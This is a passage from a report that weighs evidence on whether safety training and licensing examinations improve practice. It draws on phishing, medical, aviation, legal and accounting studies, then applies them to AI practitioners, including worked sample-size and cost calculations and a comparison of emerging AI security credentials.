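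On average, the share of people who clicked was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31 per cent for one about holiday policy. Training made almost no difference to how many people clicked on the holiday message. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once.

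More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who had completed an interactive session later had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking than others in the interactive groups. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, since employees who completed a static page did not improve in the same way. But completion was not random, and people willing to answer every question may be more careful anyway.

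Employees also had to take a security course every year. Those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because nobody assigned the dates at random and there was no group that had never taken the course.

The trial helps explain why earlier research looked more promising. Volunteers in laboratory studies often spent several minutes on the material, and 15 minutes in one study, whereas hospital staff had patients waiting. An AI company that makes its engineers click through an annual safety course should expect attention more like the hospital staff's than the volunteers'. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to AI work, because opening an email takes a second and designing a test can take a week.

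Training for health professionals has had somewhat better results. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 215 studies with more than 28,000 health professionals. In 65 comparisons between a meeting and no intervention, the share of professionals who followed the recommended practice rose by an average of 6.8 percentage points, for example from 50% to about 57%. The median rise was 4 points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.3 to 13 points.

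Patients' outcomes improved less, by an average of 3.3 percentage points and a median of 0.1, so in about half of the comparisons patients gained almost nothing. This would be expected if behaviour is only one of the things that affect health. Cochrane rates the certainty of both findings as moderate. An older analysis of 31 studies, which *Effective in-service training design and delivery* summarises, also found a medium effect on doctors' knowledge but a small one on their performance and on patients.

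The direction of these results probably carries over to AI practitioners, who are also skilled, busy and set in their habits, but the size may not. Medical meetings usually promote practices that researchers have already tested, such as prescribing a particular drug, and observers can check records to see who adopted them. People who teach AI practitioners have fewer such practices to promote. For those they do have, such as checking from inside a sandbox that it has no internet connection, it seems reasonable to expect a gain of a few percentage points.

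### Learning on the job with an AI assistant

Practitioners learn much of what they know by working, and AI assistants have changed how they work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the whole solution. All the programmers then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

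The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 per cent of the marks, though the paper gives 17 per cent. The gap was largest on finding errors, the skill people most need to check AI-written code. The group without the assistant met more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned. The assistant did not make the work significantly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to it.

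Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. The programmers chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn. The school mathematics trial, in which hints did less damage than full answers, is better evidence for the same idea. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that people asked for help more often when it was easier to get.

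*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why a company could miss the problem. Controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI help can improve people's immediate performance while their later ability to work without it stays flat or falls. But companies can see what people produce with AI much more easily than what they are learning. The hospital's developer might deliver agent-written code on time for a year, and nobody would find out that she can't spot its faults until one of them hurt a patient.

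Shen and Tamkin measured learning over about an hour, not safety at work, and coding agents now do far more than GPT-4o did. They expect agents to reduce learning further, because an agent leaves the user less to think about. Their preliminary studies also suggest that people who know a rule and have agreed to it may still break it when nobody is watching. On the first platform they tried, 35 per cent of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The main study used another platform and screen recordings.

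### Pilots and young drivers

Aviation and driving are among the few fields where researchers have been able to compare training with accidents. Crew resource management teaches pilots to communicate, divide work and speak up when a colleague makes a mistake. It is a closer model for training the hospital's developer than most technical courses are, because she too may have to contradict someone senior. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations. Participants rated the training about 4 out of 5, and it had a medium effect on their knowledge and large effects on their attitudes and behaviour.

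Large effects on behaviour are rare in this literature, so the result is encouraging, but the analysis did not cover accidents. In a study of American naval aviation, O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) tested the knowledge of 172 people, surveyed the attitudes of 553 aviators and examined the rate of mishaps linked to crew coordination from 1997 to 2007. The aviators valued the training and generally knew its content, but there was little evidence that it had affected the mishap rate. A modest reduction in accidents could have gone undetected, because serious mishaps are rare and their rate also changes with aircraft and missions.

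AI companies could borrow aviation's method, but they would need a procedure for raising objections that both developers and managers learn. A co-pilot who speaks up is following a procedure that the captain has also learned. If only the hospital's developer takes the course, her manager may still see her objection as disloyalty.

Driver education is an example of training that might even increase harm. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) reviewed trials of courses for teenagers. In one trial, 27.5 per cent of the students who took a course later crashed as drivers, compared with 26.7 per cent of the others. In another, the figures were 16 and 14.5 per cent. Both differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign in either trial that the courses prevented crashes.

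The courses did lead students to get their licences earlier, which may have cancelled out any benefit. If a course made each young driver 5 per cent less likely to crash in a given year but put 10 per cent more of them on the road, their crashes would rise by 4.5 per cent (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). The extra drivers are also young, and Roberts and Kwan note that people aged 17 to 21 in the United Kingdom held 7 per cent of licences but made up 13 per cent of the drivers in crashes that caused injury.

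Something similar could happen with AI. A hospital might let a new graduate deploy a model that suggests drug doses only because she has a safety certificate. If the course made new graduates slightly more careful but their certificates doubled the number of such models in use, patients could be worse off. Nobody has shown that this happens, but evaluators could check for it by recording what work people are given after a course and how well they do it. An employer can reduce the risk by matching duties to proven competence, as the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires, instead of relying on the certificate alone.

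### What goes with larger effects

Teachers commonly recommend practice with feedback, exercises that resemble the job, prompts at the moment of decision and support from employers. The evidence for these features is uneven and conflicts in places.

Fairly good evidence supports using feedback in training. In Cochrane's review, meetings that included it tended to have larger effects, as did those that set goals, let professionals compare themselves with their peers or gave them social support. The programmers who learned Trio unaided also got a kind of feedback each time their code failed. But the phishing pages gave immediate feedback on a realistic task at the employee's own desk, and they achieved little because people closed them. Employers therefore have to set aside time for exercises so that people don't skip them.

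The evidence for interactive teaching is less clear. The analysis of 31 studies found larger effects when sessions were interactive, used several methods and brought together small groups from one specialty. Cochrane's reviewers instead found larger effects for lectures, but judged the evidence from direct comparisons too weak to say which was better. Training in specific skills was also associated with smaller effects. These patterns come from comparing different studies, and the reviewers examined many possible factors, so some may have arisen by chance. Organisers may also choose practical training for harder problems, which could explain the smaller effects. Cochrane's data partly fit this explanation, because meetings about simple behaviours seemed to work better than meetings about complex ones.

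The findings on prompts also seem to conflict. A request for secure storage roughly tripled the number of freelancers who provided it, but follow-up prompts were associated with smaller effects in the medical studies, and the ACM code had no measurable effect. Differences in what the prompts asked for may explain part of this. The freelancers received a specific request for the job from the client who was paying them, whereas a code of ethics covers a whole profession, and readers must work out how it applies to the task at hand. In phishing research that Ho and colleagues describe, employees who got training did no better than those who got only an email warning them of consequences. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder. An AI company could put a specific request in its release form, for example by asking for the date on which someone last tried to reach the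 internet from inside the sandbox.

Employer support is probably important, but these studies provide the least evidence about it, because researchers can rarely randomly assign the support managers give. When the job description asked for security, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted an offer of €100, while 14 of 20 accepted €200. One freelancer who had left security out asked for an extra €20 to add it. Freelancers in the better-paid groups also delivered secure code more often at first, 11 of 22 compared with 6 of 20, though the difference could be due to chance. These results hint that developers treat safety as extra work, so a manager who asks for it without allowing more time or money may not get it.

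### Why severe failures are hard to study

None of these studies measured how AI practitioners test or release a system. The obvious trial would train some of them and count the disasters that follow, but disasters are too rare. Suppose that 1 release in 1,000 causes severe harm and that training halves the rate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of releases needed in each group is roughly

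*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rates without and with training. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, each group needs about 47,000 releases. The few companies that build the most capable models will not release that many in decades.

Researchers can instead measure a common behaviour that should prevent the rare harm. If 30 per cent of untrained practitioners miss a fault planted in a model, and training lowers this to 15 per cent, the same formula gives about 118 people per group. Colleagues influence one another, so a company should assign whole teams at random. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.2 between teammates, it would need 1.8 times as many people, or about 43 teams per group. A large company could do this by training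 half of its teams in spring and the rest in autumn, and testing everyone in summer.

Researchers should present the faults as part of ordinary work, as the freelancers' task was, because people may take more care when they know researchers are watching. They would have to agree with the company beforehand that no unsafe model could reach a customer, and tell the practitioners about the study afterwards. Researchers should record whether each practitioner found and reported the fault, and whether the manager then delayed the release. If most trained practitioners report the fault but managers release the model anyway, another course for engineers won't solve the company's problem.

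Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and a severe failure may be one that nobody foresaw. Companies could therefore also count near misses, such as a sandbox that someone found open before any model used it. Near misses are more common than disasters, and researchers do not have to plant them. But a practitioner who has learned to look for near misses will report more of them, so a successful course could make a company's record look worse. To tell better reporting from worse safety, someone would have to search the logs of trained and untrained teams for near misses in the same way, whether or not anyone had reported them.

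## Whether examination results predict safe practice

Even if a course does little to change how people work, an examination could still protect the public by identifying the people who already work safely. The case for licensing requires both that people with higher marks practise more safely and that the public is safer when the law requires everyone to pass. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. For example, if hospitals already refuse to hire the developers who would fail, making the examination compulsory changes almost nothing.

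Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of an examination result, so the same result can be valid for one use and not for another. A hospital might reasonably use marks to choose between two developers, but showing that the lower-scoring one should never work in AI would take much stronger evidence.

### Doctors' marks and their patients

Medicine has the best evidence on this question, because hospitals and regulators record what happens to patients. Since the 1990s, Canadian doctors have had to pass a clinical skills examination, in which they question, examine and advise people trained to act as patients. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed all 3,424 doctors who took it between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 they had practised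 for 6.5 years on average, and regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them.

The researchers compared complaint rates with marks in this examination and in an earlier written one, allowing for each doctor's sex, specialty, province and country of training. The table shows the effect of a mark two standard deviations lower, which is the gap between a candidate who scores higher than about 84 per cent of the others and one who scores higher than about 16 per cent.

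| Part of the examination | Change in rate of upheld complaints |
|---|---|
| Skills: communicating with patients | 38% higher |
| Skills: taking a history and examining | No significant change |
| Skills: solving problems | No significant change |
| Written: making clinical decisions | 51% higher |
| Written: multiple-choice questions | 25% higher |

Tamblyn and colleagues think the decision questions may have predicted complaints because they covered the points in a case where doctors are most likely to make a mistake that affects the patient. An AI examination would probably predict safe practice better if it focused on the decisions that lead to accidents.

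The marks are still a poor guide to any one doctor. Doctors who scored in the lowest quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, or about one every 23 years. Those in the highest quarter had 2.51, or about one every 40 years. Location made a bigger difference, since doctors in Quebec had about half the complaint rate of similar doctors in Ontario. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of harm. More than half of those upheld were about attitude or communication, and about 90 per cent led only to a warning.

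Deaths are a clearer measure. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied doctors who had trained abroad and worked in the United States. Patients were more likely to die if their doctor had scored lower on the American licensing examination about a decade earlier. Norcini and others later found a similar link in a wider group of doctors in Pennsylvania.

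*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Pennsylvania data, covering 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes or chronic lung disease. A licensing score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 per cent lower odds of the patient dying in hospital (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 11 per cent). Since 2.7 per cent of the patients died, this amounts to between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

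*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for a voluntary certificate. The study covered 455,120 hospital stays of older Americans under 6,898 newly trained doctors. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0 per cent less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter, a difference of about three deaths per 1,000 patients. The difference was also about three per 1,000 after 30 days, which suggests that the better-scoring doctors were not just delaying deaths by a week or two.

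Gray and colleagues also found no significant link between patient deaths and the ratings that supervisors gave these doctors at the end of their training, even ratings of knowledge. But in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) studied 9,340 doctors and found that low ratings for professionalism and communication predicted complaints in the first year of practice. The hospital's developer might similarly need both an examination and a supervisor's rating. An examination could show whether she can find a fault in a model, while a supervisor is more likely to know whether she reports the faults she finds.

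The organisations that run these examinations took part in much of this research. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which sets the certification examination. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) describes a "straight line" from good marks to good outcomes, which overstates a difference of three patients in 1,000. ABIM has since reported the same 8 per cent gap for a repeat assessment. The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the Canadian examinations, helped to fund Tamblyn's study. Researchers need the marks that these organisations hold, but the organisations have a reason to want a positive result.

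### Other explanations for the link

Doctors with high marks may get jobs in better hospitals, where patients would do well under almost any doctor. Gray and colleagues dealt with this by comparing doctors within the same hospital, but not every study can do so. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* (Markovic, 2022) describes research on American lawyers in which differences between their jobs probably explained much of the link between examination results and discipline. Lawyers in Tennessee who had needed two attempts at the bar examination were later twice as likely to face discipline as those who had passed first time. In Connecticut, researchers also had the lawyers' grades and law schools, and once they took these into account, the bar examination no longer had an effect of its own. Graduates with weaker records more often worked alone or in small firms, where a lawyer with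 no office staff can easily forget to return a client's call.

Differences between employers could also make AI practitioners' examination marks look more predictive of safe practice than they are. An engineer with low marks may end up at a start-up with no security team, while one with high marks may join a company where colleagues review her work. If the start-up has more incidents, a researcher who ignored the employer would attribute the difference to the engineers.

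Abulela and colleagues estimated that differences between doctors accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between hospitals for about 12 per cent. This gives some support to sceptics who would rather target employers than individuals. But the estimates do not adjust for how ill the patients were, so the hospitals' share partly reflects which patients they admit.

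Another possibility is that careful people both study harder and work more carefully. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, reports that students who do well in medical school examinations tend to do well in licensing examinations, so licensing marks partly measure something candidates already had in medical school. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in postgraduate examinations to later sanctions. It also notes that Norcini and colleagues implied a causal link in their 2014 study without discussing causation directly.

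A licensing board may not care why marks predict safe practice. If careful people get higher marks, the examination helps the board find them, whether or not studying made them careful. The reason matters more to teachers, because if studying doesn't make students more careful, coaching them for the examination would raise their marks without making their future systems any safer. Coaching could also weaken the link between marks and safety. Doctors' marks have kept some predictive value even though careers depend on them, but marks in a new AI examination with a few predictable questions might not.

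### People who failed are missing from the data

Most of these studies probably understate the link, because people who never pass a licensing examination can't practise and so never appear in the results. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether marks predict how well developers find faults, but every developer she can study scored between 70 and 80. Even if marks matter a great deal, differences in experience or luck will easily hide the effect of so few points.

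If marks and performance follow a normal distribution and a straight-line relationship, the correlation among people who passed is

*r*<sub>pass</sub> = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup> + *r*<sup>2</sup>*u*<sup>2</sup>)

where *r* is the correlation among all candidates and *u* is the standard deviation of marks among those who passed, divided by the standard deviation among everyone. If the lowest tenth fail, *u* is about 0.84, and a true correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.26. If the lower half fail, *u* is about 0.60 and the correlation shrinks to 0.19.

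The formula can't be used to work out how dangerous the people who failed would have been, because it relies on the straight line continuing below the pass mark. Tamblyn and colleagues found no clear departure from a straight line for communication. For clinical decisions, however, complaints rose as marks fell from 600 to 450, on a scale with an average of 500, with no systematic trend outside that range. If there were also no trend below an AI examination's pass mark, candidates who failed badly would be no more dangerous than those who only just passed.

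The Canadian study included a rare group of 52 doctors who, while the new rules were coming in, received licences without ever passing the clinical skills examination. But at the average complaint rate, a group that size would receive only about ten upheld complaints in 6.5 years, too few to tell whether these doctors were unusually risky.

### What happened when states changed the rules

Researchers study whether requiring an examination makes the public safer by looking for natural experiments, in which the law changes in some places and stays the same in others. A good example is the decline of the diploma privilege, under which several American states admitted graduates of their own law schools to practice without a bar examination. Marquette University Law School reports that by 1980 only Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wisconsin still did so.

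All of these states except Wisconsin dropped the privilege during the 1980s. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, Rozema (2021) compared graduates of the four states' law schools who were licensed before the change with those licensed afterwards. He also tracked lawyers in nearby states whose rules had not changed. For example, if the rate of public sanctions had fallen by two percentage points in the four states and by one point in their neighbours, he would have attributed a fall of one point to the new rules.

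Rozema found no clear difference in public sanctions during the first ten years of lawyers' careers. After 25 years, 3.9 per cent of the lawyers who had to pass the examination had been publicly sanctioned, compared with an estimated 5.1 per cent without the requirement, or about one fewer sanctioned lawyer for every 83 admitted. The states also changed other rules at around the same time. In his conclusion, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021), he warns that his figures measure the combined effect of all the changes and that four small states in the 1980s may not be typical.

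Markovic doubts that the bar examination caused the fall, because the effect of an examination taken at the start of a career should appear early and then fade. All four states also introduced a professional ethics examination. Markovic cites other work in which Rozema estimated that this ethics examination cut misconduct by about 20 per cent. If that estimate applied here, it would account for 1.0 percentage point of the 1.2-percentage-point fall. An AI board might then gain more from testing whether engineers know their duty to report a dangerous fault than from testing general knowledge.

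Wisconsin complicates this. It kept the diploma privilege and does not require the ethics examination either, yet Markovic found that clients and others filed 7.4 complaints a year per 100 lawyers there between 2015 and 2017, almost exactly the average of 7.3 for the states with data. Lawyers with the privilege made up 62.9 per cent of those practising in Wisconsin and accounted for 62.0 per cent of its 666 public disciplinary cases from 2005 to 2019, or 64.0 per cent if cases against lawyers based elsewhere are excluded. Neither difference from 62.9 per cent is statistically significant.

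This evidence is weaker than it looks because the lawyers who sat Wisconsin's examination had studied at other law schools, so the comparison mixes the effect of the examination with that of the school. The examination may also have had a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the in-state cases suggests that lawyers with the privilege could have had anywhere from 12 per cent fewer cases each to 25 per cent more than lawyers who sat the examination. Finally, only 12.9 per cent of the cases involved incompetence, and even a perfect test of legal knowledge would do little to prevent misconduct such as stealing clients' money.

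American states, at different times, raised the education required for a Certified Public Accountant's licence from 120 to 150 credit hours, in effect adding a fifth year of university. Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used the differences in timing to measure the effect. Fewer people entered the profession, and the rule kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under it did no better in the job market than other accountants, left public accounting at similar rates and wrote no better.

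Barrios did not count faulty audits, so his study may have missed benefits of the extra year. It also can't show whether the accountants' examination works, because candidates had to pass it both before and after the change. The study is more relevant to the part of Sharma's proposal that would make degree courses compulsory. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, found that the drop in new candidates was 13 per cent greater among minorities, apparently because of differences in family income. According to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*, at least half of the states have been creating routes that accept experience in place of some of the required study.

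The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from childbirth. Between 1900 and 1940, many American states and cities began to require midwives to hold a licence, which usually meant training and passing an examination. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared places that adopted these laws at different times, and found that the laws reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 per cent and may have modestly reduced deaths among infants. The study can't separate the effect of the examination from that of the training midwives did to pass it.

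### Why the results differ

The midwifery laws probably helped because many midwives had little formal training, and a midwife who did not know how to prevent an infection could easily kill a mother. The lawyers had already spent three years at law school when the four states began to examine them, and most of their later misconduct had nothing to do with ignorance of the law. Bar examinations also keep few people out, because most of those who fail pass later. Markovic cites a study of more than 23,000 law graduates in which about 95 per cent eventually passed.

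A modern study of midwives shows that the effect of licensing depends on what people could do before the law changed. Kiser used records of American births from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began to license midwives who are not nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, with little sign of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These licences gave women more choice of midwife, whereas the earlier laws restricted who could practise.

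An engineer at a leading AI company has usually passed several rounds of interviews and works with skilled colleagues. She is more like the law graduates, and a general examination would probably add little. A self-taught developer who connects a purchased model to patients' records, and whose work nobody checks, is closer to the early midwives. Many of the teams that built the faulty COVID-19 tools may have been in a similar position. If so, an examination in basic safety would help most in ordinary companies and hospitals, where the systems are less powerful but the practitioners vary more in skill.

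### How many people an examination would exclude

To see what a licensing board would have to weigh, suppose 1,000 people sit an AI safety examination and 100 fail. Suppose also that, if all 1,000 were allowed to work, 4 per cent of those who failed and 2 per cent of those who passed would cause a serious incident during their careers.

| | Candidates | Would cause an incident | Would cause none |
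|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| Passed | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| Total | 1,000 | 22 | 978 |

Excluding everyone who failed prevents 4 of the 22 incidents (18 per cent), but it also bars 96 people who would have caused none, or 24 for each incident prevented. The other 18 incidents still happen because far more people passed than failed.

Even this estimate is optimistic. If employers fill the 100 jobs with people who pass, two of the new recruits will cause incidents, so the net reduction is two. If half of those who failed pass at a second attempt without becoming safer, the reduction falls to one. The example also assumes that people who fail are twice as likely to cause an incident, but after adjustment, doctors in the lowest quarter for communication had only about 1.5 times the complaint rate of those in the highest.

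Whether the exclusion is worthwhile depends on how bad the incidents are. Suppose it costs $200,000 to bar one person, counting her lost career and the useful work that goes undone. Barring 100 people then costs $20 million, so preventing four incidents is worthwhile only if they would cost more than $5 million each on average. The next table uses assumed costs of $1 million for an ordinary incident and $10 billion for a catastrophe.

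| Share of incidents that are catastrophic | Average cost of an incident | Harm prevented | Cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $4 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $11 million | $44 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 100 | $101 million | $404 million | $20 million |

The balance shifts in favor of a strict examination when about 1 incident in 2,500 is catastrophic. A board can therefore justify one for people who work on the most dangerous systems, even if the same examination would be unfair and wasteful for people who build a shopping assistant.

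In the last row, though, even a person who passed would cause about $2 million of harm on average (2 per cent of $101 million), ten times the cost of barring her. By the same reasoning, nobody should do the work until other safeguards have made it less dangerous. The examination lowers the expected number of catastrophes only from 0.22 to 0.18, so a board that took the risk seriously could not rely on it as the main protection.

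The calculation also assumes that people who fail are twice as likely as people who pass to cause a catastrophe, and not only an ordinary incident. No study has tested this. The most capable AI systems are mostly controlled by people who would pass easily, and a catastrophe might come from a mistake that neither they nor their examiners had thought of.

### The records AI work lacks

Nobody can yet replace the invented figures in this example with real ones. The medical researchers could link an individual doctor's marks to particular patients. The Medical Council of Canada gave regulators each candidate's name, sex, medical school and graduation year. The regulators matched these to their own files and gave the researchers the results under code numbers instead of names. But the regulators could not match 8.6 per cent of the candidates, and those candidates had lower marks than the rest,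 so gaps in the records can leave out the people it is most important to study.

A national register lets researchers do this on a large scale. *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* (Spittal, Bismark and Studdert, 2019) used complaints about 715,415 Australian practitioners in 14 health professions. AI practitioners have no comparable register and no examination that most of them take. When a company reports an incident, it normally names the model and perhaps the outside organisation affected, but not the engineers who set up the test.

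| Medical record | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Marks of everyone who took the examination | Marks of everyone, including people who failed, and the number of attempts |
| Register of licensed doctors | List of practitioners, with their employers and duties |
| Doctor in charge of each hospital stay | Who designed, ran and approved each test, and who could change the system's access |
| Patients treated or years of practice | Releases and test runs, including those in which nothing went wrong |
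| Deaths, readmissions and upheld complaints | Incidents and near misses, which every company grades in the same way |
| Patients' ages and illnesses, and the hospital | The system's abilities and access, the time allowed and the employer's other safeguards |

Responsibility would be the hardest item to record, because dozens of people may work on an AI release, while a hospital patient usually has one doctor in charge. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, staff at two companies failed to notice the open internet connection, and it is not obvious whose marks a researcher should link to that failure. She could use the team's average mark, or record who was responsible for each check. Engineers might also stop reporting near misses if they thought the reports would be used against them. Code numbers like the Canadian ones would help, as long as employers never saw the list matching numbers to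 names.

Such a study would need about 8,000 candidates to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, given the rates in the worked example. About 800 of them would have to be people who failed and did the work anyway. Researchers would need fewer candidates if they counted near misses or planted faults instead.

AI researchers have an advantage over medical researchers because they could study the work of people who fail. In most countries, someone who failed an AI safety examination today could still legally build and test AI systems. A body that introduced an optional examination could ask candidates, before they saw their marks, for permission to follow their work for five years. It could then measure how often those who failed caused harm, although volunteers might be more careful than the profession as a whole. This would no longer be possible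 once the law required people to pass the examination before practising.

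## How to design an examination of safety competence

ISC2, a non-profit association of cybersecurity professionals, is developing an optional examination in AI security. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 10,000 volunteers helped with the first stage, that ISC2 wants 3,000 people to sit a pilot in December 2026, and that the examination may go on sale as early as January 2027. Security is only part of safety competence, but any examination of AI practitioners would go through much the same stages.

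### Working out what the job involves

Examiners start with a job task analysis, a survey of what competent people in a job do. ISC2 asked members and non-members to fill in such surveys, help write questions and sit the pilot exam (*Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard*, 2026).

Surveys of this kind usually ask how often people do each task and how much harm a mistake could cause. The table shows one way to turn the answers into shares of the marks, using invented answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

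| Task | Frequency | Harm | Share by frequency alone | Share by frequency × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review who can access a system | 5 | 2 | 50% | 42% |
| Write up test results | 3 | 2 | 30% | 25% |
| Check that a sandbox is isolated | 2 | 4 | 20% | 33% |

The choice of formula matters for safety because many tasks that prevent serious accidents are rare. New surveys can also change an existing examination. After its latest survey for the Certified in Cybersecurity examination, ISC2 (2026) gave governance and risk their own section, worth 17.3 per cent, and cut the weight of security principles from 26 to 24 per cent.

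With 10,000 replies, the sampling error would be only about one percentage point. But a large sample doesn't correct for who replied, and ISC2 addressed its invitation to cybersecurity professionals. A survey also records what people do now, which may not be what they should do. If few practitioners check whether they can stop an agent, that task will get a low frequency score and few marks in the exam.

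The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) worked with an advisory board on the content of its AI governance credential, according to IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024). A board can include good practices that are still uncommon, but a few members' opinions can have too much influence. CompTIA (2025), which runs IT certification examinations, uses expert workshops and an industry-wide survey. An AI safety board could add incident reports as a third source and award marks for any check that would have prevented a real accident, even if few people perform it.

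### What current AI credentials cover

The results of the survey go into a content outline, which tells candidates what the examination covers. ISC2's pilot has six domains:

- AI concepts and security fundamentals
- governance, ethics, risk and compliance
- data management, privacy and model security
- secure architecture, engineering and control of access
- secure operations and incident response
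- threats, testing and lifecycle management

Neither misalignment nor outside verification appears in these domain titles. Either would fit as a topic within testing or governance, but a single topic is likely to get only a few questions. This emphasis is not surprising, because ISC2 set out to study how cybersecurity professionals apply established security principles to AI.

Three other organisations already offer credentials in AI security or governance, including ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, and the IAPP. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* describes its security credential, AAISM, and the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* describes its credential, AIGP.

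| Credential | Intended for | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| CompTIA SecAI+ | People with about two years of hands-on security work | Securing AI systems (40%); using AI for security (24%); governance, risk and compliance (19%); basic concepts (17%) |
| ISACA AAISM | Security managers | Technologies and controls (38%); governance (31%); risk management (31%) |
| IAPP AIGP | AI governance staff in any industry | AI systems and their effects; responsible AI principles; how laws apply to AI |

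CompTIA's objectives do not mention misalignment, and use "alignment" only to mean alignment with corporate objectives. They come closest with "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power than its task needs, and with "autonomous systems" in a list of risks. The topic closest to outside verification is "third-party compliance evaluations". A candidate could know which rules such an evaluation covers without being able to judge whether a developer's safety claim is true. CompTIA warns that its lists are not exhaustive, so other topics may come up.

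None of the 22 tasks that ISACA lists for AAISM mentions misalignment. Candidates should be able to design tests of AI systems, oversee their outputs and verify that a supplier's product meets security requirements. A hospital that buys a model needs someone who can check this. ISACA also has a credential for auditors, AAIA. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 46 per cent of the marks to AI operations, including how to test and supervise AI systems. AAIA is probably the closest of all these credentials to outside verification.

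All four organisations also sell training. ISACA has sold a course, a review manual and the examination together for one price. IAPP bases its training and its examination on the same document, and CompTIA sells SecAI+ products in bundles. ISC2 (2026) charges $40 for short AI courses, or $32 for members. It launched an AI Security Academy in November 2026, a few weeks before the pilot.

A body that sells courses for its own examination earns more if candidates believe they need the course to pass, and its teachers may coach them on the style of the questions. Its courses may still be good, because the body should know what candidates need to learn. CompTIA's examination is accredited under ISO 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, which requires them to manage the threat that selling training poses to their impartiality. At the least, the people who write the courses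 should never see the questions. The body could also publish pass rates for candidates who took its course and those who didn't, although keener candidates may be more likely to pay for the course, which would account for some of the difference.

### Writing the questions

Volunteers usually write questions in workshops, and other experts then check that each has one best answer. "What is a sandbox?" is a poor question because someone can learn the definition and still run a dangerous test. A better one gives the candidate a decision. Suppose a hacking test will run overnight, and the network diagram shows no internet connection. The candidate has to choose what to do first:

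- check the diagram again
- tell the model that it has no internet access
- ask the model whether it can reach the internet
- try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox

The last answer is correct, and each of the others is a mistake a busy practitioner could make. In the Canadian study of doctors, questions about clinical decisions predicted complaints better than ordinary multiple-choice questions did.

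Even a good multiple-choice question only requires the candidate to recognise the right answer, whereas at work she has to come up with it herself. Examiners can get closer to the job with oral questioning, practical tasks on a working system, or case reviews in which the candidate assesses a file of evidence. The table compares them on cost, closeness to the job and reliability, which is how consistent a candidate's marks would be if she sat another version of the examination.

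| Format | Cost | Reliability | Closeness to the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Expensive to write well, almost free to mark | High, because candidates can answer many questions in an hour | Low |
| Practical task | Expensive to build; cheap to mark if a program can check the result | Low for one task, better with many | High |
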